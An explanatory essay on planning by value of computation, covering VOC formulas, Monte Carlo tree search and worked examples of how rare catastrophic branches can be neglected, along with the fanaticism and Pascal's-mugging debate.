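# Whether planning by value of computation neglects rare catastrophes

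## Choosing what to think about before acting

Metareasoning is deciding which computations to perform, and when to stop and act. Agents such as chess programs, route-planning robots and people need it because they don't have time to work through every consequence of every option. One approach estimates the value of computation (VOC) for each possible piece of thinking, which is how much it can be expected to improve the agent's final choice, minus a penalty for the time and computing power it uses. The agent then performs the computations with the highest VOC and deliberately leaves most possible futures unexamined. Those futures may include some that are very unlikely but disastrous.

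The usual standard of rational choice is expected utility. For each action, the agent multiplies the worth (the "utility") of every possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest total. The agent uses its own probabilities, so it can meet this standard without being omniscient, but it would need unlimited speed. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* gives the example of a chess program that would eventually find the right move but might take $10^{50}$ times too long.

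An agent with limited time has to choose computations as well as actions. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, call the choice of an action the object-level decision and the choice of a computation the metalevel decision. For a chess player, moving the rook is an action, while spending a minute working out what happens after that move is a computation. Thinking more about the most promising action is often a poor use of time. If the rook move is plainly good, another minute on it won't change the player's choice, and the player may do better to examine a doubtful sacrifice that could turn out to win.

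### Where the idea came from

In 1966 the decision analyst Ronald Howard worked out how to estimate the value of a piece of information before obtaining it, by its expected effect on a later decision. Two years later James Matheson noted that the same method could estimate the value of analysing a decision. The statistician I. J. Good independently proposed in 1968 that a chess program could use the idea to control its search. Good also distinguished "type I" rationality, which ignores the time and effort of thinking, from "type II" rationality, "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Russell and Subramanian take that wording from a 1971 paper, though *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) traces the distinction to 1952.

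Horvitz and his co-authors applied the idea to a medical emergency. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing. She may be in mild distress or in respiratory failure, and a computer assistant must recommend for or against a mechanical ventilator. A needless ventilator could lead to a long hospital stay and a high risk of a fatal illness such as pneumonia. Untreated respiratory failure carries a high risk of cardiac arrest. The assistant recommends the ventilator if the probability of respiratory failure exceeds a threshold, and it can refine that probability with more calculation on a large network of medical knowledge. But if she is in respiratory failure, she gets worse while it calculates. The net value of more calculation is the expected gain from a better recommendation minus the expected harm from the delay.

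Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied the idea to game-playing programs in papers published between 1988 and 1991. Their 1989 paper, *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, treated each step of a search as a decision, like a move on the board. The resulting program keeps running the computation with the highest expected net value until no computation's expected net value is positive, then plays the move that looks best.

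Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, written in 1990, tested a refined version at the board game Othello. The opponent used alpha-beta search, the standard method of looking a fixed number of moves ahead while skipping lines that cannot matter. With alpha-beta looking six moves ahead, the program won six games to two and examined 76,371 positions to the opponent's 4,640,323, or about one-sixtieth as many. This saving in work is the main result. The wins alone prove little, because Russell had adjusted the program's penalty for time until it played at least as well as alpha-beta.

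### Putting a value on a computation

Let $Q(a)$ be the expected utility that the agent now assigns to action $a$, and let $Q_c(a)$ be the figure it will assign after running computation $c$. It does not yet know what $c$ will reveal, so it averages over the possible results:

$$\mathrm{VOC}(c) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_a Q_c(a)\big] - \max_a Q(a) - \mathrm{cost}(c)$$

The value of computation (VOC) is the expected value of the best action after the computation, minus the value of the action the agent now prefers, minus the value of the resources the computation uses.

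Computation improves an agent's expected outcome only if it might change which action the agent takes. A coherent agent cannot expect further thought to raise or lower its estimate of an action's value on average, because it would already have adjusted the estimate. If the agent will take the same action whatever the computation reveals, the computation has no expected benefit and only uses resources. Russell calls a position in a game tree irrelevant when no change in its value could alter which move looks best, and his program does no computation on such positions.

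A small problem from Hay and colleagues shows how the formula works. There are three actions:

- a gamble, which pays 1.5 or −1.5 with equal probability;
- a steady option, which pays 1.75 or 0.25 with equal probability;
- a fallback, which pays a known amount, set here at 0.

The agent can give up 0.2 to find out what the gamble would yield, and another 0.2 to find out what the steady option would yield. On average the gamble is worth 0 and the steady option is worth 1, so the agent now prefers the steady option.

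If the agent examines the gamble, half the time it finds a value of 1.5 and switches. Otherwise it stays with the steady option, worth 1. The average is 1.25, so the VOC is 1.25 − 1 − 0.2 = 0.05, and the computation is worth running. If the agent examines the steady option instead, it finds a value of either 1.75 or 0.25. Both are higher than the 0 that each alternative is worth on average, so the agent never switches, and the VOC is −0.2. On these figures, the only computation worth running is one about an action the agent does not currently favour.

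These figures are one-step VOC, also called myopic VOC, because they assume that the agent must act right after this computation. Full VOC, or dynamic VOC, also counts the later computations that this one makes possible or worthwhile. In the example, if the steady option turns out to be worth only 0.25, it becomes worth giving up another 0.2 to examine the gamble. Counting that possibility raises the value of first examining the steady option from −0.2 to 0.0125. This value is only slightly positive, but it makes the computation worthwhile, whereas an agent using one-step VOC would have skipped it.

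Sezener and Dayan (2020), in *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS*, make the same point with two rooms, one holding two boxes and the other five. Each box holds an unknown sum drawn from the same distribution, and a person chooses a room and keeps the contents of one box in it. If the person must pick blindly, the rooms are equally good. If the person can look inside the boxes before picking, the room with five is better because it offers more chances to find a large sum. The value of entering a room therefore depends on the thinking the person can do once inside.

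An ideal agent would use full VOC, but computing it exactly is generally intractable. The agent would have to plan all its future thinking to decide what to think about now, and that planning takes time too. Most practical systems therefore use one-step VOC or something close to it. Russell and Wefald did so in their Othello program, even though they showed that the assumption behind it fails in general.

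Thinking can't be worth more than the value of perfect information, which is the expected gain from learning the true value of every action before choosing. In the example, an agent with perfect information would earn 1.3125 on average instead of 1, so thinking can be worth at most 0.3125. *Learning to Select Computations* (2018) presents an algorithm that learns which computations to choose, using the fact that the value of information lies between its one-step value and the value of perfect information.

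Simple regret is the value an agent loses when the action it finally chooses is not the best one. If the agent takes the steady option and receives 0.25 when the gamble would have yielded 1.5, its simple regret is 1.25. Tuisov (2027), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, uses this measure to analyse procedures judged only by their final output. For these procedures, nothing that happens during deliberation counts except the resources it uses.

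### Planning by simulated futures

Many planners think by simulation. They have a model of how the world responds to actions, and they use it to play out possible futures. One simulated future, run from the present state to an end point, is a rollout. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is a widely used planner of this kind and powered many of the strongest programs for the board game Go. It grows a tree whose root is the present state and whose branches are possible actions and their results. Each round has four steps:

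1. Selection: starting at the root, the planner follows branches already in the tree until it reaches a state with some successor it has not yet added.
2. Expansion: it adds one such successor to the tree.
3. Simulation: from there it plays on to an end point or for a fixed number of steps, using a quick rule for choosing actions, which may simply pick them at random.
4. Backup: it takes the total reward from this simulated future and updates the estimated value of every state and action along the path back to the root.

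The planner repeats the round until its time runs out. The agent then takes the action at the root that the accumulated results favour.

Each round is a computation, so choosing where to send the next rollout is a metalevel decision of the kind Russell and Wefald studied. However, when Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári introduced the standard selection rule, UCT, in 2006, they took it from the mathematics of bandit problems instead. In these problems, a gambler faces several slot machines and must learn which pays best while playing for real money. Hay and colleagues object that the gambler loses money on every bad pull, whereas a planner uses the same computing time on a simulated future whether it ends well or badly. A rule designed to protect the gambler's winnings therefore steers a planner away from actions that currently look bad, even when examining them further would be informative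 and take little computing time.

An agent that simulates its own ruin a thousand times loses only a little time, and it may learn something that saves it from real ruin. An accurate value of computation would include that full benefit.

### A small chance of a large loss

Suppose an agent must choose between two actions. Action B always yields 0. Action A normally yields 10, but if a hazard is present, it has a 0.01 probability of yielding −10,000 instead. Before thinking further, the agent assigns a prior probability of 0.05 to the hazard being present.

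If the hazard is present, A is worth

$$0.99 \times 10 + 0.01 \times (-10{,}000) = -90.1$$

and B is clearly better. If the hazard is absent, A is worth 10. Weighing the two cases by their probabilities gives

$$0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times (-90.1) = 4.995$$

Since 4.995 is more than 0, the agent now prefers A. On its present beliefs that is the correct choice, even though A has a 1 in 2,000 chance of disaster (0.05 × 0.01). That risk cuts the value of A to about half what it would be in a safe world.

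Thinking can reduce only one of the two uncertainties here. The agent could find out whether the hazard is present by examining its own model more closely. Sezener and Dayan call this uncertainty computational, meaning that the model already determines the answer but the agent has not yet worked it out. The probability of 0.01 describes a chance event that is resolved only after the agent acts, so planning cannot reveal its outcome. The agent would learn from a useful computation whether A is worth 10 or −90.1 in its situation.

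The path from A through the hazard to the loss is a catastrophic branch, meaning an unlikely course of events with a loss large enough to change which action is best. An agent could neglect such a branch in two senses.

The agent could know about the branch and still neglect it by giving it less thought than the expected loss warrants. For example, it might spend its time working out whether A is ordinarily worth 9 or 11 instead of whether the hazard is present. The first question applies to almost every future the agent can foresee, but the answer can't change the choice, because A is worth more than B either way. The hazard is present in only one case in twenty, but learning that it is present would reverse the choice.

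The agent could also fail to find the branch. Suppose it doesn't already know about the hazard and learns about A only from rollouts, drawn at the probabilities in its model. On average, one rollout in 2,000 ends in the loss. After a few hundred rollouts, the agent will most likely have seen A yield 10 every time, and it will record A as a safe action worth 10. A formula for VOC that uses only those results can't correct this by itself, because A beats B in all of them and nothing in them suggests that more computation could change the choice.

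## What an exact value of computation gives to a rare disaster

An agent that already gives the hazard some probability is better placed than one that knows A only from its rollouts. In the example, the agent gives the hazard a probability of 0.05, values A at 4.995, and prefers it to B, which is worth 0.

Suppose the agent can settle the matter by reading the relevant part of its model. With probability 0.95 it finds no hazard and takes A as before. With probability 0.05 it finds the hazard, switches to B, and gets 0 instead of an expected −90.1. Before subtracting its cost, the check is worth

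$$0.05 \times 90.1 = 4.505$$

This is also the value of perfect information here, because nothing else the agent could learn by planning would change its choice. The size of the loss counts as much as its probability, so a rare hazard can still be a high priority for the agent. If the hazard were ten times rarer but made A ten times worse when present, the check would still be worth 4.505.

Rollouts are a much weaker way to learn the same thing. Every rollout of A runs on the same model, so the hazard is in all of them or in none. If it is there, each rollout has a 0.01 chance of ending in the loss. The next rollout has a 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 chance of exposing the hazard, so it is worth 0.0005 × 90.1, or about 0.045. If the hazard is present, a batch of 100 rollouts has about a 63.4% chance of exposing it, so the batch is worth 0.05 × 0.634 × 90.1, or about 2.86.

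The direct check is worth a hundred times as much as one rollout, although both concern the same disaster. The attention a disaster gets under exact VOC therefore depends on which computations the agent can perform. If running a rollout subtracts 0.1 from utility, an agent that can only simulate will take A without simulating. If checking the model directly subtracts 1, an agent that can do so will check, and will avoid the hazard if it is there.

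If each rollout lowers the agent's payoff by 0.02, simulating is worthwhile at first. The agent continues until it sees the loss or until 84 rollouts in a row yield 10. After 84 such rollouts, its probability for the hazard has fallen to about 0.022, the next rollout is worth slightly less than 0.02, and the agent takes A. If the hazard is present, the agent has a 43% chance of missing it. The agent took the remaining risk into account when it stopped, though someone who knew about the hazard might still call that neglect.

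Hay and colleagues proved that, under the best policy, the expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In the example, this limit is 4.505 / 0.02, or about 225 rollouts, and the agent runs about 83 on average. The limit rises in proportion to the value of perfect information, so a rare disaster with high stakes can justify a long investigation.

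The limit applies only to the average number of computations. Hay and colleagues describe an option that succeeds half the time and a rival that succeeds either one-third or two-thirds of the time. If the penalty for each simulation is small enough, the best policy keeps simulating the rival as long as the counts of its successes and failures differ by at most one. The number of simulations can therefore exceed any fixed limit, although very long runs are extremely unlikely. The proof also assumes that utilities are bounded, meaning there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be.

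### Why information gain can miss what VOC finds

A planner could instead choose the computation that removes the most uncertainty. The usual measure is information gain, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty, in bits. Learning the result of a fair coin toss yields one bit. Tuisov shows that this rule can favour an almost worthless computation over a valuable one.

In the construction, an agent has to guess two hidden facts, and it can look up one of them first. One fact is the result of a fair coin toss. The other is whether a rare condition holds, which has probability 0.01 in the version below. A wrong guess about the coin costs 0.001 and a wrong guess about the condition costs 1. (Tuisov divides both costs by 1.001 so that the total never exceeds 1.)

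| Computation | Information gain | VOC before cost |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the coin | 1 bit | 0.0005 |
| Look up the rare condition | 0.081 bits | 0.00999 |

Without looking, the agent would guess that the rare condition is absent and be wrong one time in a hundred. It would be wrong about the coin half the time, but those errors do little harm. An agent that maximizes exact VOC therefore checks the rare condition. An agent that maximizes information gain checks the coin, which gives twelve times as much information but one-twentieth of the value. It would still check the coin even if errors about it mattered so little that checking had almost no value.

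Information gain is the right measure for some tasks. Tuisov proves that it equals one-step VOC when the agent's final output is a probability forecast, penalized by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. A forecaster scored this way has reason to learn about the coin, but an agent that must act also has to consider how bad a mistake would be.

Although a lot of information may be worth little, very little information can't be worth a great deal unless the stakes are high. Tuisov's bound on one-step VOC is

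$$\mathrm{VOC} \le L_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{I}{2}}$$

where $L_{\max}$ is the largest loss a wrong choice can bring and $I$ is the information gain, in units called nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). The loss must depend only on the fact that the computation is about.

For the rare condition, the bound is 0.167, about 17 times the true value. For a single rollout in the hazard example, the information gain is about 0.0015 nats and the largest expected loss from a wrong choice is 90.1, which gives a bound of 2.47 against a true value of 0.045. The bound is too loose to rank computations, but it shows why a planner can't dismiss a computation as uninformative without looking at the stakes. Dividing the information by 100 divides the bound by only 10, and multiplying the largest loss by 10 then restores it. The bound exists only if losses are limited.

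### When the value is zero

The exact VOC of thinking about a disaster is sometimes zero. If an earthquake is equally likely and equally harmful whether the agent takes action A or B, learning more about it would change the value of both actions by the same amount and leave the choice between them unchanged. Ignoring the earthquake would be a mistake only if the agent had overlooked another action, such as leaving the area, and the error would then be in its list of actions, not in the VOC.

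The agent's prior probabilities can also produce a value of zero, and this case is more troubling. The direct check was worth 4.505 because the agent already gave the hazard a probability of 0.05. Had it started at 0.0005, it would have valued the same check at 0.045, less than the 1 needed to justify it, and skipped it. Had it started at zero, it would have given the check no value at all. Simulating from a model without the hazard wouldn't help either, and by Bayes' rule no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

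Here the calculation is sound, but its inputs are wrong. Tuisov acknowledges in general terms that VOC needs a predictive model of computations the agent has not yet run, and that a faulty model can rank them wrongly. An agent with limited time will find such faults hard to avoid, because thinking up possible disasters takes time too. The agent can reserve some probability for disasters it hasn't thought of, but it must then estimate how bad they would be and which computations might uncover them, and the VOC formula doesn't show how to make either estimate.

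A finding may also be useless for the present choice but valuable later. If B instead yields −200, the agent takes A even when the hazard is present, because −90.1 is better than −200, so the direct check has no value for choosing between them. But suppose the agent can, after choosing A, add protection that prevents the loss but lowers the payoff by 20. Adding it without checking would reduce the expected payoff from 4.995 to −10. Adding it only when the hazard is present raises the payoff in that case from −90.1 to −10. The check is therefore worth 0.05 × 80.1, or about 4, but an agent that considers only the choice between A and B would value it at zero.

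Hay and colleagues note the same gap in tree search. Many game programs reuse old rollouts at later moves, so a rollout's value includes its effect on those moves. Hay and colleagues say that counting this effect would take "a nontrivial extension" of the theory. Their own program values each rollout as if it would discard the result after the current move. It stops early when that value is low and saves the rollouts it has not run for later moves. Tuisov excludes from the framework any agent that alternates between thinking and acting.

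The same VOC formula would include the value of preparation if the agent compared whole plans, such as "take A, and buy protection if the hazard is present". The omission comes from describing the decision too narrowly, but it is still serious in practice because much of the benefit of foreseeing a disaster comes from preparing for it.

None of these cases shows exact VOC giving a known disaster less weight than its expected loss. Giving the worst outcomes more weight than that requires changing what the agent maximises, for instance to conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%.

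### When tiny probabilities take over

Weighing probability by loss can also fail in the opposite direction. If A and B in the original example each also carried a far-fetched disaster of its own, with a probability of one in a trillion and a loss of $10^{20}$, each action would lose a further $10^8$ in expectation. These losses cancel, so the agent would still prefer A by 4.995.

A computation that settled whether A's far-fetched disaster is real would almost certainly show that it is not, which would put A ahead of B by about $10^8$. The VOC is therefore about $10^8$, some 22 million times the value of checking for the ordinary hazard. Even a computation that was equally likely to raise or lower the far-fetched probability by just one per cent of its current value would be worth about 500,000. The agent would spend its time on far-fetched disasters and might never check for the ordinary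 hazard.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, described how such stakes could dominate an AI's choices. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to kill a number of people far too large to write out in digits. One standard way of setting prior probabilities gives lower probabilities to hypotheses that need longer computer programs to express them. But a short program can specify an enormous number, so the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. The AI's choices would then depend on tiny differences between tiny probabilities.

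Bostrom (2009) retells the story in *Pascal's mugging* as a dialogue in which all the amounts are finite. The mugger offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for a wallet worth one happy day. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger will keep the promise. He calculates an expected gain of nearly 100 happy days and hands over the wallet.

For some agents, VOC has no meaningful value. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) considers an agent that gives some probability to every environment a computer could simulate, and whose utility depends on what it perceives. If utility is computable and has no lower limit, the expected utility of every policy is either undefined or minus infinity. The proof constructs a series of environments in which the stakes grow faster than the probabilities shrink. Infinitely many of them change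 the expected utility sum by at least one unit each, so it never settles on a finite value. VOC is the difference between two expected utilities, and for this agent neither is finite.

*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) offers a partial solution, using an extended number system that gives many such gambles precise infinite values. An agent could then compare some gambles that ordinary arithmetic cannot rank. But infinite stakes would still outweigh any finite ones, so the agent would still spend its deliberation on them.

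Philosophers disagree about whether being moved by tiny probabilities, which many call fanaticism, is a mistake. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Jeffrey Sanford Russell (2021) states the view for losses as the claim that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is even worse.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why it is hard to reject the view that a tiny chance of an enormous payoff can be better than a much likelier small one. In their example, someone holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten times as many years, with a 0.1% lower chance of paying out, and keeps repeating the offer. Each swap looks good, but after 50,000 of them the chance of getting anything is below one in $10^{21}$. Anyone who rejects the final ticket must either refuse one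 of the swaps, however large the gain, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas construct the same puzzle with years of suffering.

Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, accepts the long shots and answers an argument from Nicholas Smith. The argument is that agents with limited time can't assign exact probabilities to everything, so any rule for them must tolerate small errors and let them treat a small enough probability as zero. Wilkinson replies that the rule about what to ignore must then tolerate small errors too, so the agent may ignore outcomes at twice the threshold, then at three times, and eventually at any probability.

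Wilkinson also argues that people who reject fanaticism can end up with preferences they know they would drop. If they are uncertain in a particular way about something they can't affect, such as how good life was in the ancient Indus Valley, they must prefer some long shot to a safe option. Yet they know they would stop preferring it whatever they learned about the Indus Valley. VOC assumes, by contrast, that an agent can't tell in advance which way more thinking will shift its judgment. *In Defense of Moderation* (Barrett, 2024) defends moderate theories against the recent arguments for fanaticism.

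A designer who wants to stop far-fetched disasters from taking up an agent's deliberation does not have to settle that dispute, but the available remedies have drawbacks. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, propose a "many muggers" reply that stays within standard decision theory: for every tiny chance of a vast reward for paying the mugger, there are others for refusing, and they offset one another. This may correct the agent's choice of action, but it does not correct its choice of what to think about, because in the example above investigating the far-fetched losses was still worth $10^8$ even though they cancelled exactly.

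Ignoring every outcome below some probability would end the problem, but Beckstead and Thomas object that the result depends on how finely the outcomes are divided. In the hazard example, the disaster has a probability of 1 in 2,000, so an agent with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 considers it. But if the agent distinguishes ten equally likely ways for the disaster to happen, each has a probability of 1 in 20,000, and the agent ignores them all.

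Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, tail discounting, which ignores the most extreme outcomes at each end of the range except to break ties. It groups the ten disasters together again. But an agent that ignores the worst 0.1% of outcomes still ignores this disaster, however finely the agent divides it, and values A at 10. A rule meant to stop agents from giving tiny probabilities too much weight therefore directly causes them to neglect rare disasters.

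De Blanc suggests giving the agent fewer hypotheses or, more simply, a bounded utility function. Dropping hypotheses brings back the problem of disasters with a prior probability of zero. With bounded utility, the agent can keep every hypothesis and expected utility is always finite, so VOC is well defined again. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that badness has a limit, since another year of suffering does not seem to matter less because many came before it.

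Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, adds that neither limits on utility nor tail discounting avoids fanaticism in general. In most real decisions, the great disaster already has a middling probability, and the agent can only shift that probability slightly, as a single vote slightly shifts the chance of a bad election result. Both methods can still give these small shifts great weight. Tarsney would instead permit agents to have no preference in some of these cases. The VOC formula would then need revising, because it assumes that the agent can always identify a best action.

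A limit on utility also has to be set at the right level. With a floor of −10,000, investigating A's far-fetched disaster is worth about one hundred-millionth of a unit, and the check for the ordinary hazard keeps its full value of 4.505. With a floor of −1,000, A is worth −0.1 when the hazard is present, and the check is worth only 0.005. If checking uses up even 0.01 units of utility, the agent will take A without checking.

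## What is lost when only the next computation is valued

Agents can seldom use the exact value of computation, because calculating it is usually harder than solving the original problem. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, by Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, gives the example of a Mars rover that must decide what to do as a sandstorm approaches. At each moment the rover can act on its current plan or keep planning. To make that choice perfectly, it would have to treat its own planning program as part of the world and predict the result of every further step the program could take.

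Lin and colleagues prove that this larger problem is at most polynomially harder than the original one, but solving it still takes too much work in practice. Setting it up may mean running the planning program to the end, and by then there is nothing left to decide. The calculation also takes time, so the rover would have to decide how long to spend on it, then how long to spend on that decision, and so on without end. Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, adds that an agent with a good planner would often do worse with perfect metareasoning than with none, because it would reach the same decision after more work.

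Most systems therefore use one-step VOC, including Lin and colleagues' planner, which performed well in their experiments. That planner recalculates VOC at every step, so it can keep thinking. But recalculating can't help an agent that has already made an irreversible choice because the next computation looked worthless.

### When one step is enough

Hay and colleagues proved that an agent using one-step VOC never computes when the best policy would stop. An agent that plans further ahead could also run a single computation and then act, so each computation is worth at least as much to that agent. The one-step agent can therefore err only by stopping too early. Hay and colleagues found that it often does, because it often takes more than one computation to change the agent's mind about an action.

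They also proved that if no computation can lead out of a set of states of knowledge, and the one-step agent would stop in every state in the set, then the best policy would stop there too. Any longer plan that starts in the set stays in it, so the plan's last computation isn't worth running and the agent should drop it. The same is then true of the computation before it, and so on back to the start.

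Both results apply to the hazard example. Suppose the agent can learn about A only from rollouts, and each rollout lowers the agent's payoff by 0.05. The next rollout is worth about 0.045, so its one-step VOC is −0.005 and the agent takes A without simulating. If the agent ran a rollout and saw a payoff of 10, the hazard would become less likely and another rollout would be worth even less. If it saw the loss, it would know the hazard was present and have nothing left to learn. No sequence of results can make a rollout worth 0.05, so stopping at once is optimal, even though the hazard may be present.

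Lowering the penalty per rollout to 0.02 doesn't change this conclusion. One-step VOC then has the agent simulate until it sees the loss or has run 84 rollouts without seeing it, which is also the best policy. Until the agent stops, the next rollout justifies its penalty, so the best policy would run it too. After that, no further rollout can justify its penalty. An agent that relies on forward rollouts here has a substantial chance of missing the hazard, but not because it values one rollout at a time.

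One-step VOC works in this case because each clean rollout makes the next one less valuable. Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2024), in *Stop! Planner Time*, point out that real algorithms rarely improve their plans so smoothly. A robot's planner may refine one route for a long time with little gain and then find a much better one on the other side of an obstacle.

### Dangers that take two steps to see

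Suppose the agent examines A by expanding a tree of possible futures, and each expansion reduces its utility by 1. The first expansion adds the state that follows A, which looks the same whether or not the hazard is present. The second adds the state after that, which shows whether it is.

The first expansion can't change any estimate, so its one-step VOC is 0 − 1 = −1, and the agent stops and takes A. Yet the two expansions together have the same effect as the direct check, which was worth 4.505, so their net value is 4.505 − 2 = 2.505. The theorem about stopping doesn't apply here, because the first expansion leads to a state in which the next one is well worth running.

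A one-step agent assigns zero value to the first expansion toward a disaster two expansions away, however large or rare the disaster is. It would also overlook a common danger or a large reward at that distance.

The same thing can happen when each computation is informative but can't change the agent's choice by itself. Suppose the agent has a quick check for the hazard that is right two times in three, and that repeated checks make independent errors. The agent prefers A as long as the hazard's probability is below about 0.1. One warning raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.095, which isn't enough to change the choice, so one check alone has no value. Two warnings raise it to 0.174, which makes A worth −7.4, so the agent switches to B. Running two checks is worth about 0.95 before their cost.

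One-step VOC can also make an agent too cautious. *Learning to Select Computations* describes an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado arrives. The penalty is 1 for evacuating a city and 20 for failing to evacuate one that the tornado damages heavily. Before any simulations, each city has a 10% chance of heavy damage, so not evacuating it has an expected penalty of 2. The manager therefore initially prefers to evacuate every city.

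If a simulation shows a city escaping serious damage, the chance of such damage falls to 5% and the expected cost of staying falls to 1, equal to the cost of evacuating. The manager gains nothing from switching, so one simulation has a one-step value of zero. A second reassuring simulation lowers the chance to 3.3% and the expected cost to 0.67, which makes staying the better choice. A manager who valued only the next simulation would therefore evacuate cities even when two simulations could have shown that staying was better. The one-step rule favours the option the agent already prefers, whether it is dangerous or safe.

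### A rule that looks past a single rollout

The problem is especially common in Monte Carlo tree search, where a planner judges actions by their average results. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and action A has succeeded in 60 of 100 rollouts and action B in 50 of 100. If the next rollout of A fails, A's average drops only to 0.594. If the next rollout of B succeeds, B's average rises only to 0.505. No single result can change which action looks better, so one more rollout of either has a one-step value of zero. Tolpin and Shimony (2012) report in *MCTS Based on Simple Regret* that such zeros are frequent.

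They replace the one-step value with a rough estimate built from three factors. Let $m_1$ be the average result of the action that looks best, $m_2$ the average for the runner-up, and $m_i$ the average for any other action $i$. Let $n_1$, $n_2$ and $n_i$ be the number of rollouts in each average.

- The possible gain. If the best-looking action turns out to be worth 0, the agent gains $m_2$ by switching to the runner-up. If action $i$ turns out to be worth the maximum of 1, the agent gains $1 - m_1$ by switching to it.
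- The chance of a switch. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, says that the average of $n$ independent results between 0 and 1 exceeds its true value by $d$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2d^2n}$. The same limit holds for falling short. Tolpin and Shimony set $d$ to the gap between the two averages.
- The share due to one rollout. A new result moves an average by an amount proportional to $1/(n+1)$.

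Multiplying these gives the estimated value of another rollout of the best-looking action and of any other action:

$$V_1 = \frac{m_2}{n_1+1}\,e^{-2(m_1-m_2)^2 n_1} \qquad V_i = \frac{1-m_1}{n_i+1}\,e^{-2(m_1-m_i)^2 n_i}$$

The planner runs its next rollout on the action with the highest estimate. In the example, the estimates are 0.00067 for A and 0.00054 for B, so the planner tries A again instead of treating both rollouts as worthless. Tolpin and Shimony use this rule only to choose the first action in each rollout and leave the rest to UCT. This combination did better than UCT alone on random trees with 32 initial actions, which were designed so that sampling every branch equally would mislead the planner.

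The rule requires rewards between 0 and 1, so a designer has to decide what 0 and 1 stand for, and this choice matters a great deal in the hazard example. Suppose the planner has run 100 rollouts of A, all yielding 10, and knows that B yields 0. If the designer scales rewards to the results seen so far, A averages 1 and B averages 0. The most the agent could gain by abandoning A is then estimated as $m_2 = 0$, and the most it could gain by finding that B is better as $1 - m_1 = 0$, however many rollouts the planner has run.

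If the scale runs from −10,000 to 10 instead, A's average is still 1, but B's is now 0.999. The gap is only about 0.001, and the possible gain from abandoning A is almost the whole scale. The estimate for A is about 0.0099 and the estimate for B is still zero, so the planner keeps sampling A. If the hazard is present, 500 rollouts of A have more than a 99% chance of exposing it.

With the wide scale, the planner finds the hazard because the estimate greatly overstates the value of looking for it. In the original units, the estimate for A is about 99, while the exact value of the next rollout is about 0.017. If the planner stopped only when the estimate fell to a rollout's cost of 0.05, it would run about 149,000 clean rollouts, although the best policy at that cost is to run none. Tolpin and Shimony considered their estimates too crude for deciding when to stop. The wide scale also requires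 the designer to know how bad the worst outcome could be before the planner has seen it.

Hay and colleagues used a rule similar to this one to decide when to stop running rollouts. It estimates the value of a block of further rollouts on one action, and the planner moves when the estimated value per rollout falls below a threshold. They built it into the Go program Pachi and played their version against Pachi with ordinary UCT, which adds an exploration bonus to each action's estimated value. On a 9×9 board, with 10,000 rollouts per move, their version won 64% of its games. Part of that advantage came from saving unused rollouts for later moves. Go also avoids the problem of scale, because the worst outcome is an ordinary defeat and defeats are common in both programs' rollouts.

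### Valuing longer sequences of computations

Hay and colleagues' blinkered policy is a more principled repair. It considers any number of future computations, provided they all concern the same action. For each action, it calculates how much the agent could gain by examining that action for as long as is worthwhile and then choosing. In the hazard example, both expansions concern A, so the policy values them together at 2.505 and the agent looks. The policy combines repeated checks for the hazard in the same way.

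Solving a separate problem for each action keeps the calculation manageable. When an action succeeds or fails at an unknown rate, with all rates equally likely beforehand, and the alternative has a known value, the best policy runs at most $1/(4c) - 3$ simulations, where $c$ is the cost of each. With $c = 0.001$, the limit is 247. A computer can solve each small problem exactly, and each additional action adds only one more.

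Hay and colleagues tested the blinkered policy on choices among 25 such actions, counting both the loss from a wrong choice and a penalty for simulating. It clearly did better than every other method they tried. The one-step policy stopped improving as the penalty shrank, because it soon reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice.

The blinkered policy still misses value that depends on examining two actions. In the earlier example with a gamble and a steady option, it does not count the option of examining the gamble after a bad result for the steady option, so it values the first look at −0.2, as one-step VOC does. It also assumes that each computation gives information about only one action, but many computations in planning give information about several.

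Sezener and Dayan extend the value of computation (VOC) to choices further down the tree. They give each action a static value, which assumes that the agent will do no more thinking, and a dynamic value, which assumes that it will resolve all remaining uncertainty before making its later choices. If the agent will do some more thinking, the action's expected value lies between the two. The value of a computation is the expected rise in the static or dynamic value of the best action.

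Sezener and Dayan's definition can assign value to a computation that improves a later choice without changing the present one. In the earlier case, the agent can buy protection after choosing A. A common formula for VOC counts only gains from switching actions, so it gives the check for the hazard a value of zero. Sezener and Dayan's definition gives it about 4, because knowing whether to buy protection makes A more valuable.

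Sezener and Dayan's planner still fails on the two-expansion example because it chooses one computation at a time, and the first expansion changes neither the static nor the dynamic value of A. The definition of value of computation also covers sequences and would value the pair of expansions correctly, but they avoid searching over sequences because that would take more computing.

Tests of the method used a tree with 128 end points and a small version of peg solitaire, in which the player tries to remove as many pegs as possible. Planning by static value gave the best results on the tree when the rewards at different end points were correlated, and tied with a rival method when they weren't. In peg solitaire, it did best when computing time was short. With more time, planning by dynamic value matched the best rival.

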